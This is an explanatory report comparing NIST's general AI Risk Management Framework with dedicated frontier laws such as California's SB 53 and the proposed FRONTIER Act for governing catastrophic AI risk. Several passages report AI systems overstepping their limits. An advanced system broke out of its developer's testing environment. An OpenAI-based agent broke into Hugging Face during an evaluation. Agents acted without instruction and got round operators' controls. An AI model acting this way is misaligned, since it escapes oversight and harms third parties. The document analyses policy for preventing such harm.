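# Should general AI risk frameworks or dedicated frontier rules govern catastrophic risk?

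## What are the two ways of governing catastrophic AI risk?

AI risk governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies that governments and developers use to try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It takes two broad forms. General frameworks cover all kinds of AI risk across sectors, regardless of the system's size. Dedicated frontier regimes apply only to the most capable models or their developers, and aim mainly to prevent rare events that could kill or injure many people at once or cause billions of dollars in damage.

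The disagreement is over whether to govern catastrophic risk through the frameworks that already cover every other AI risk or through instruments that legislators and companies build for it alone. Both kinds already exist, often in the same country. In the United States, the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, according to a November 2026 account by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Several bills that would set mandatory rules for frontier AI have yet to become law, but California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed their own statutes.

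### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or injury, or of damage on the scale of a billion dollars or more. Each law sets its own figures. California's come from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which was the first frontier AI safety law in the country according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing. The full text stands in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, and the definition has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

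- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Both parts of SB 53's definition of catastrophe have to hold. Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists the casualty figure and the three behaviours as if any one of them were enough, which makes the law look broader than it is. A model that coached an amateur through releasing a pathogen that killed a hundred people would meet the definition, provided the coaching went beyond what anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. But if thousands of swindlers each used a chatbot to write convincing letters and together stole two billion dollars, SB 53 would not count it as a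 catastrophe. The threshold applies to each incident rather than to the total, and no single theft would come near it. Humans would also have directed every theft.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill keeps the same figures, but it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and does not count falls in the value of equity as damage.

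Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and unsafe automated decisions. One example is a scammer cloning a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money. Catastrophic risks are defined by their size and present harms by their timing, so the two categories can overlap, and a single model can be a source of both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists deceptive content, offensive cyber capabilities and biased outputs together among the dangers of frontier AI.

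A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often define the frontier by danger, as AI capable enough that it could pose severe risks to public safety. Legislators need something they can measure before anyone knows what a model can do, so they usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and count the developer's later fine-tuning towards it.

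The best-known general framework in America is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023) describes it as voluntary, not specific to any sector or use, and open to organisations of all sizes. A hospital with a diagnostic tool and a laboratory with a frontier model can both use it to govern, map, measure and manage their risks. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists the qualities the framework associates with trustworthy AI, which include privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety and security. International bodies also publish general standards, including ISO 31000 for the risks of any organisation and ISO/IEC 23894 for AI in particular.

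SB 53 is the standard example of a dedicated frontier regime. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents. The statute calls this plan a "frontier AI framework", which is easy to confuse with frameworks like NIST's. "Frontier safety policy" is a clearer term for a company's own published account of which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

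### The case for each

Those who want to keep extreme risks inside general frameworks argue that catastrophic risks require the same basic steps as other risks. Somebody has to identify the risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, decide how much of it to accept and reduce the rest. Engineers in aviation and medical devices have been doing this for decades. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. The policies often didn't explain what the company means by risk, why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into a likelihood and a severity, all of which the standards treat as basic. On this view, a separate regime would replace a mature discipline with a less developed one.

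Frontier rules have to define which models count as frontier, so they may also miss dangerous models that fall outside the definition. California's legislators acknowledged in the preamble to SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. A framework without a size limit would already cover those models.

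Advocates of dedicated frontier rules reply that established risk management was developed for a different kind of system. Most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier AI, as the 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues points out, and their drafters had in mind narrow systems, which do one job. Risk managers usually start by specifying what a system is for, but a general-purpose model can be used for almost anything, and the uses that matter most for catastrophic risk are ones its developer never intended. The same paper adds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

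General standards are also slow to update. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, does so every three to twelve. Company policies have also introduced practices that the general standards lack. A 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues found that the main general standards do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents and that risk standards rarely include testing by outsiders, though several developers' policies made at least some provision for one or the other.

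The political argument for dedicated rules is about who bears the burden. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defended the bill on the ground that it falls on a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. A single set of duties would be either far too strict for a firm that sorts invoices or too mild to be useful for a model that might help to make a weapon. Advanced models also pose risks that invoice-sorting software does not. Franklin's colleague Erin Houchin of Indiana pointed to an event of that same week, when one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

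Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI catastrophe would be a very large case of something familiar or a kind of event that familiar methods miss. It is probably some of each, so the two positions are more compatible than they sound. The 2025 comparison recommends combining the rigour of the standards with the frontier-specific measures in the company policies. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would leave general statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights in force. The two sides still disagree about whether the binding duties, expertise and money for catastrophic risk belong under general frameworks or dedicated frontier rules.

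### Four choices that hide behind the labels

Choosing between general and dedicated governance involves four separate decisions: which harms the rules cover, which models or companies they apply to, which body is in charge, and whether the rules are binding. Three American instruments address them as follows.

| Choice | AI RMF | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | AI risks of all kinds | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
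| Models or companies | Any organisation, any AI system | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties as revenue and AI spending rise |
| Body in charge | NIST, which publishes but does not enforce | California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license private verifiers |
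| Binding? | No | Yes | Yes, if Congress passes it |

The bill's text is still changing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by late November 2026, Trahan had released an outline of a rewrite that would preserve stricter state laws, but no full text.

Harms and companies are the easiest pair to confuse, because laws on the biggest developers tend to address the biggest harms. But a legislature could make frontier developers test their models for racial bias as well as for whether they can help with weapons, or it could apply a rule meant to prevent catastrophe to every user of AI, however small. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, divides the work by harm and assigns each part to a level of government. At a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith,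 2026), he wanted states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

SB 53 shows that a regime can be dedicated in one respect and general in another. The harms and companies it covers are as narrowly defined as any in American law, but legislators created no AI regulator. Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, an existing agency that normally handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The law also draws on general frameworks by requiring each large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards into its plan.

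Rules can be binding to different degrees. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety policy and decides much of what it says, but must then follow it or face penalties. The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further for the very largest developers by having an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body, judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The civil penalty would run to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

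Guidance issued in October 2026 mixes the two approaches differently. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had issued ten practices for frontier developers to use when AI agents act without instruction and get round their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The practices are for as narrow an audience as SB 53, but they are voluntary, come from agencies with far wider remits, and are based on NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents. NIST's AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and develops methods for evaluating them, did NIST's share of the work. The institute was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its name now includes "Super Intelligence" and is shortened to CAISSI.

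Separating the choices makes it easier to see what each argument supports. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which is a good reason to confine some duties to those companies but not a reason to found a new agency. If developers break voluntary promises, that counts against voluntary rules, but a binding general law might work as well as a binding frontier law. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk needs its own experts may still be content for them to work inside NIST.

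### Crowding out and dilution

Legislators, regulators and researchers have limited time, money and public attention. Critics of dedicated regimes worry that devoting these to a catastrophe that has not happened leaves less for addressing the discrimination and fraud that people suffer now. A frontier law might even let a government claim to have dealt with AI without helping those people.

Critics of general frameworks worry that an organisation working through one long list of AI risks will put most of its effort into the frequent and measurable ones, and treat a catastrophe without a track record as just another entry. The organisation may then complete its paperwork without doing specialist testing for a risk that could kill thousands, or without giving anyone the authority to stop a release.

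### Timeline

- 26 January 2023: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- 2023: the first frontier safety policies
- 2023: the first AI safety institutes
- 2024: the European Union's AI Act
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom's signature of California's SB 53, in effect from 1 January 2026
- 23 July 2026: introduction of the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives

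## How does a general framework handle a catastrophic risk?

Under NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a developer uses the same procedure for a possible catastrophe as for a biased hiring tool. The framework's definition of risk, adapted from the international standard ISO 31000, combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. The developer works through four functions: writing policies and assigning responsibilities (Govern), working out what a particular system might do and whom it might hurt (Map), testing the system (Measure), and deciding what to do about the results (Manage).

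The four functions break down into 72 outcomes, such as having clear roles or a plan for switching a system off. An organisation may pick the outcomes that suit its needs and resources. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists them, describes them as neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence.

### A model that can attack a power grid

Suppose a developer has trained a model to write and repair software. Shortly before release, the developer tests it on a mock-up of an electricity company's network. The model finds a flaw, breaks in and reaches the controls without human help. Criminals or a hostile state might use the model to cut off power to a real city.

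The developer should have done most of its Govern work before the testers began. NIST asks for documented roles and lines of communication, so the testers should know whom to call. It also asks executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk, and the company to arrange for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information. The usual result is a risk policy that names the people responsible. NIST lets the company decide how much authority each person has, including whether the head of security can stop a release or only advise against it.

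Under Map, the developer describes what the model is for, where customers will use it and what harm it could do, including through unintended uses. NIST then asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. An engineer could estimate reasonably well how many homes would lose power and for how long. Likelihood is harder to estimate. NIST suggests basing it on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback, but no earlier model could do this. If a blackout would cause $10 billion of damage, an annual probability of 1 in 100 gives an expected loss of $100 million, while 1 in 10,000 gives $1 million. The developer may have little evidence for choosing between them. It also has to decide which attackers to consider and how much skill to assume they have. The result is an impact assessment, which should be enough for an initial decision about whether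 to go ahead.

The Measure function starts with the most significant risks. NIST asks the developer to record its test methods, test under conditions similar to real use and write down any risks it cannot measure. The developer chooses the tests and the pass mark, and produces a test report. It should involve experts who did not build the model, independent assessors, or both, so a company can follow the framework without using anyone from outside. For a hacking model, one important quantity is uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. NIST is still working out how to measure uplift. In November 2026 its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new name for AI.)

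Under Manage, someone decides whether development or release should proceed. NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk:

- mitigate it, for example by blocking hacking requests and monitoring accounts;
- transfer it, for example by buying insurance;
- avoid it by not releasing the model;
- accept it.

The developer records its decision, any remaining risk, and its plans for monitoring, incidents and shutdown. NIST specifically asks it to document the remaining risks to the model's buyers and users. The people left without power would often be neither, but the framework's Map function covers harm to society, and NIST also asks developers to tell affected communities about incidents.

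A developer that followed NIST's framework would have documents an auditor could use to trace its decision from the first worrying test to the release or cancellation of the model. But NIST does not require the developer to hire an auditor, publish the documents or send them to the government.

### How much risk is too much?

The most important decision NIST leaves to developers is their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are prepared to accept. One of the Measure outcomes is that the developer demonstrates that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed this tolerance. Because the developer sets the limit, this test need not be demanding. Suppose one company refuses to release any model that adds more than a one-in-a-million annual chance of a deadly blackout, and a second company accepts one in a thousand. With identical models and test results, they could make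 opposite decisions and both follow the framework.

NIST has a reasonable explanation for not setting a risk tolerance. Its framework has to serve every sector, and tolerable risk depends on the use. Under the framework, organisations should follow existing legal or professional limits where there are any, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own. Leaving the choice to organisations works better when the one taking the risk would also suffer most of the harm. A developer keeps the revenue from a hacking model, but if someone uses the model to cause a blackout, other people suffer most of the harm.

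Leaving the limit open therefore lets a private company make a public decision. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on work by the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who say that any risk-based regulator must decide what level of risk is tolerable. Fry also argues that some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of a bad outcome. If that is true of the hacking model, even a precise risk limit would be hard to apply. A company could still use a limit based on capability, such as refusing to release any model that can break into the mock network unaided.

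NIST comes closest to setting a limit in a passage about prioritizing risks. It says that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the developer can sufficiently manage the risks. But NIST doesn't define catastrophic risk, although SB 53 does, and it doesn't explain when such a risk is "present". The risk from the hacking model might count as present as soon as the testers see what the model can do, or only once outsiders can get access to it. The recommendation is also in the framework's introductory part, not among its 72 outcomes, so a team working only from the list of outcomes would miss it.

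The main international standards do not fill this gap. ISO 31000 describes a general process for setting risk criteria, assessing risks, treating them and reviewing the results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies specifically to AI management and requires an organisation to carry out risk assessments, impact assessments and internal audits. ISO 31000 is guidance, like the RMF. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, which makes compliance easier to check than with the RMF. But the certificate covers the company's management system, and a company with excellent procedures could still set a high risk tolerance and release the hacking model.

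### Proposals for writing extreme risks into the framework

While NIST was still drafting the RMF, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley offered it text on extreme risks. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), they noted that NIST was open to covering catastrophic risks but wanted guidance that organisations could act on. They assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write such guidance, so they drafted small additions that would fit existing company procedures without imposing unreasonable costs.

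Barrett and colleagues' most concrete addition is to Map. They adapted NIST's existing scale for rating the impact of threats to information systems, adding factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. They also wrote guidance on identifying unintended uses and misuses. Using these additions, the developer of the hacking model would look for criminal uses of what it sells as a programming tool, and could rate the impact of a city losing power. If the developer could not estimate a probability, it would still have to leave a record that someone else could check. That record would make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it had looked for a risk, though it would not improve the estimate.

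The same paper rejects a sharp division between catastrophe and fairness, pointing out that disasters often fall hardest on disadvantaged people and that many harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe. Its guidance includes human rights for this reason.

Barrett and colleagues also recommended a separate profile for general-purpose AI. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or sector. The Berkeley group published one in 2023 and later updated it. It adds that companies building general-purpose models should set thresholds for unacceptable risk, search for dangerous capabilities with red teams (testers who act as attackers) and keep track of important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. The original RMF calls for a developer to document its risk tolerance, while the Berkeley profile calls for it to treat that tolerance as a limit it will not exceed. The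 developer still chooses the limit.

NIST published its own Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, according to the home page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks range from false statements and privacy violations to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and offensive hacking comes under information security. Some of the actions are closely relevant to catastrophic risk. The profile says that before building highly capable models, developers should plan how they will test for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities and how they will respond to the results. They should also set minimum thresholds for approving a release and have a plan for halting development.

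The profile gives these tests the backing of a federal agency, which the Berkeley documents never had. It sets no numerical thresholds, and a developer is free to follow 150 of the suggestions and skip the one about hacking. Some critics think long lists like this make rare disasters easy to overlook.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a more recent proposal, cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while they complied with formal procedures. An AI company could do the same by completing every document in our example without asking whether anyone should build the model. Kierans and colleagues want the next version of the RMF to include guidance against this and to ask for written reasons for decisions that trade risk against other goals. They also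 suggest that a federal body could certify companies' practices, and that certified companies could have their legal liability capped. Certification would bring the RMF much closer to a regulatory regime, and the certifying body would have to decide which practices are good enough.

### One system for every kind of risk

Supporters of integration say a single framework gives a company one vocabulary and one set of records. In the hacking case, one team tests what the model can do and another protects it from theft. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the second team needs to know, and a shared risk register helps.

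NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft that takes this idea further by putting AI in one portfolio with cybersecurity, privacy and supply-chain risk. Companies would express each risk in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives could compare it with their other risks and budget accordingly.

These terms mainly measure losses to the company. Suppose the blackout costs a city $10 billion and the developer is worth $2 billion. Its shareholders cannot lose more than $2 billion, so the other $8 billion may never appear in a calculation based on the company's finances. A company can avoid this by recording harm to outsiders separately, but it has to choose to do so.

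Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is changing its communications to say "super intelligence", which now covers ordinary AI systems as well as the most advanced ones. Readers can no longer assume that the phrase in a NIST document refers to frontier models.

A second argument for integration is that other industries have already developed many of the necessary methods. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made this case in AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025). He identified four features of AI risk and matched each one to a field that already deals with it:

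| Feature of AI risk | Field to learn from | Method to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| It changes quickly | Finance | A named owner for each risk, and regular meetings of the owners |
| It often involves an adversary | Cybersecurity | Separate analysis of the attacker and the defences |
| It covers many kinds of harm | Enterprise risk management | Both internal and external audit |
| Much of the harm falls on society | Environmental risk assessment | Assessment of several kinds of harm and evidence together |

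Murray's cybersecurity method would improve the Map step in our example. The developer would ask who wants to attack a power grid, what they can already do, what the model adds and which defences they would face. Murray warns that developers can underestimate a risk if they ignore attackers' incentives, and overestimate it if they ignore the obstacles an attacker would meet in society.

The sources agree less about whether the nuclear industry is a useful model. Murray thinks it probably isn't, because reactor technology changes slowly, while Kierans and colleagues consider it the closest parallel to frontier AI. Both may be right, because they want to borrow different things. A reactor inspection schedule might be useless for models that change every few months, but lessons about the danger of ignoring bad news apply in any industry.

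There is some evidence that safety methods from other industries transfer to AI. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Rismani and others which found that hazard-analysis tools from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in machine-learning systems, as long as developers keep monitoring those systems after release. Finding these problems does not show that the tools prevent accidents.

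Incident response may need more adaptation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the report warned that incident procedures built for conventional software may "fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants also feared that automated attacks and failures of AI agents might happen too quickly for people to respond. NIST plans to update its existing incident guidance to cover AI, which gives some support for integration but also shows that the existing guidance was not ready for AI.

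### Covering the organisations that use AI

SB 53 puts its main duties on developers, whereas the RMF also covers the organisations that deploy AI. This matters because a customer may connect a model to equipment the developer knows nothing about. If an electricity company bought the hacking model to look for weaknesses in its own network and followed the RMF, it would monitor the model and plan for its failure.

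NIST has begun to write guidance for companies like this one. On 7 April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for operators of critical infrastructure. Its examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits, and robots with backup safety systems. The profile is also meant to take account of old equipment and the need for systems that fail safely. So far NIST has published only a short outline of the profile.

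That profile is for operators that use AI, but an attacker with a powerful model can cause a blackout at a company that has never used AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile partly covers this case. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft includes defending against hostile uses of AI, as well as securing AI systems and using them for defence. Potential victims may therefore get more help from NIST's cybersecurity guidance than from the RMF, though neither influences the attacker.

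### Could courts give the framework force?

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the RMF, but a court might later count that against the company. In American negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care can be liable for the harm that results. Barrett and colleagues thought that courts and insurers might come to expect reasonable use of the RMF as part of that care. Kierans and colleagues go further, claiming that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force.

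The precedent is a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. On this reasoning, an AI company cannot excuse skipping a test by pointing out that its competitors skip it too.

The case does not establish that reasonable care means following the RMF. A court could treat the framework as evidence of what a careful developer would do and weigh it against other evidence. That might help the victims of a blackout if the developer never tested for hacking, or read the test report and ignored it. It would help them less if the developer followed every step but chose a reckless risk tolerance, since NIST does not say what tolerance is reasonable. It is also uncertain how courts will use newer NIST guidance. Crowell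 & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's briefing, says only that the Cyber AI Profile could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs.

Liability also has less effect when the possible damage is far greater than the company could pay. A developer that expects any very large disaster to bankrupt it has little financial reason to care how large the disaster is. The nuclear industry faces the same problem, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues say that the cap ensures quick compensation but acknowledge that it does not limit the harm itself.

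### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for not concentrating on frontier models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, over policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands. They expect those policies to become harder to enforce as capable models get cheaper to build.

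Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can reliably distinguish good uses from bad ones. A model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information about whether the email is for a sales campaign or a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse downstream of the model, in tools such as email filters and browser warnings, which have more information to work with. In the electricity example, this might mean using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software before attackers find them. The operator could also make sure its engineers can restore power when the computers fail.

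These precautions are worth taking whatever the developer does with its model, and they would help against human hackers too. Whether they are enough depends largely on timing. An attacker could use the model on the day of its release, while an electricity company may need years to replace old equipment. Defenders have more time if the developer delays the release or first gives access to the people who repair the software. Both measures restrict the model, so resilience may depend on the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer not to rely on.

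The argument for resilience also gives less direct support to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (RMF) than it seems to. The framework's four functions are meant for managing the AI systems an organisation builds or uses, but resilience to a blackout depends heavily on utilities, software suppliers and emergency services, whose most important preparations may have nothing to do with AI.

### Does the framework work, and what will replace it?

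No published study appears to show that organisations which adopt the RMF cause less harm than similar organisations which do not. When NIST released version 1.0, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. A fair comparison would be difficult because companies that volunteer to use a risk framework are probably more careful to begin with, and catastrophes are too rare to compare between companies. Researchers could instead study whether the framework leads developers to find dangerous capabilities earlier, or to delay releases they would otherwise have approved. At present, the case for the RMF rests on the good sense of its steps and on experience in other industries.

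NIST is also revising the framework, according to a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023). The notice says that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. One of the categories under Govern covers workforce diversity, so the revision will probably affect the list of outcomes as well as the introduction. None of the three deletions would change how the framework deals with catastrophic risk or who sets the tolerance for it, and NIST has not said whether it will revisit either.

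NIST's AI programme page, last updated on 30 September 2026, mentions a new framework for evaluating AI systems but no draft of the revised RMF. Developers still use the January 2023 version.

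## What do dedicated frontier laws require, and of whom?

Dedicated frontier laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable models, regardless of how customers use those models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave the best-known justification for this approach in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), about six months after NIST published its framework. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such laws would cover, and others worked at universities and research institutes.

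The alternative Anderljung and colleagues had in mind is a separate rule for each use of AI. For example, a law on hiring tools applies when an employer screens applicants, and a medical regulator examines a diagnostic tool before hospitals buy it. This works if officials can name the use in advance, influence the person using the tool, and correct their mistakes afterwards. The paper described three problems that make each of these tasks harder with frontier models.

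### Three problems with regulating uses

Developers can predict that a bigger model will do better on average, but not exactly which skills it will gain. Users may also find new skills after release by training the model further or connecting it to other software. Because of this "unexpected capabilities" problem, officials cannot write rules for some uses in advance, since nobody has thought of them yet.

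The big developers have partly reduced this problem by routinely testing for weapons knowledge and hacking, but it is still hard to predict what a model will do with a known skill. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI knew it was testing hacking ability, but it had not meant the model to attack another company.

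The "deployment safety" problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is available. Attacking a power grid is already illegal, so a rule against using AI to do it adds little, and someone planning a mass killing is unlikely to obey either law. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted to regulate the developer, who is easier to find and has more to lose.

Developers that keep a model on their own servers have better defences than in 2023. They can screen requests and close suspicious accounts. These defences don't help if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away. The Hugging Face breach also involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. A law about customers' uses would not have applied because there was no customer, so the argument for regulating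 developers now extends beyond the deployed models that Anderljung and colleagues addressed.

Their last problem is proliferation. A capability can spread because a developer publishes the weights, because somebody steals them, or because a competitor works out how to build a similar model. A government can ban a hiring tool after finding that it discriminates, but it cannot retrieve published or stolen weights from thousands of hard drives, so checks have to come before release. This matters less for a model that only the developer can run, since the developer can switch it off. Proliferation is also a problem for frontier laws, because a competitor that reproduces a dangerous capability with less computing power may fall below their compute thresholds.

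Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting so that officials know what companies are building, and enforcement, possibly including licences. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes what such standards might require, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or estimating the likelihood and impact of the main risks. NIST recommends much the same steps, but these standards would make them mandatory. The paper suggests that governments start with broad principles, supervise companies closely and write more specific rules as they learn.

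### What the laws have in common

Suppose, as before, that a developer has a model that can break into an electricity company's controls. A frontier law first needs a coverage test to determine whether it applies to this developer, usually based on training compute and then revenue. It also needs a definition of catastrophic risk to determine whether a blackout would be serious enough to count.

Dedicated frontier laws require developers above a certain size to publish a safety plan explaining how they look for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and what they do when they find one. These developers must report serious incidents to the government. Some laws and bills also require an outside audit, and fines give developers a reason to comply. A power to stop the model is the least common provision.

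California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both laws with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
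|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with extra duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Two higher tiers, set by revenue and AI spending over 36 months |
| Catastrophe, in a single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Same figures | Same figures |
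| Safety plan | Developer publishes and follows its own | Developer publishes and follows its own | Same, but the plan must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, for the two higher tiers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
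| Power to stop a model | No | No | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent |

Illinois's SB 315 is also a dedicated frontier law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it with SB 53 and RAISE among the "closely related" state laws that the federal bill is meant to replace.

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Utah's HB 286, which used California's compute and revenue thresholds but would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use. It died in the state senate after the White House objected. The bill shows that legislators can use a frontier law's coverage test to address present harms as well as catastrophic ones.

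The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach was a computer break-in, so it would not fall into that category unless somebody was physically hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception also shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours. This is uncertain because the bill does not define loss of control.

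A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have covered the breach. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems that companies offer to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover an unreleased model, which has no revenue.

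### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July 2026 divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each higher tier have all the duties of those in the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
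| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
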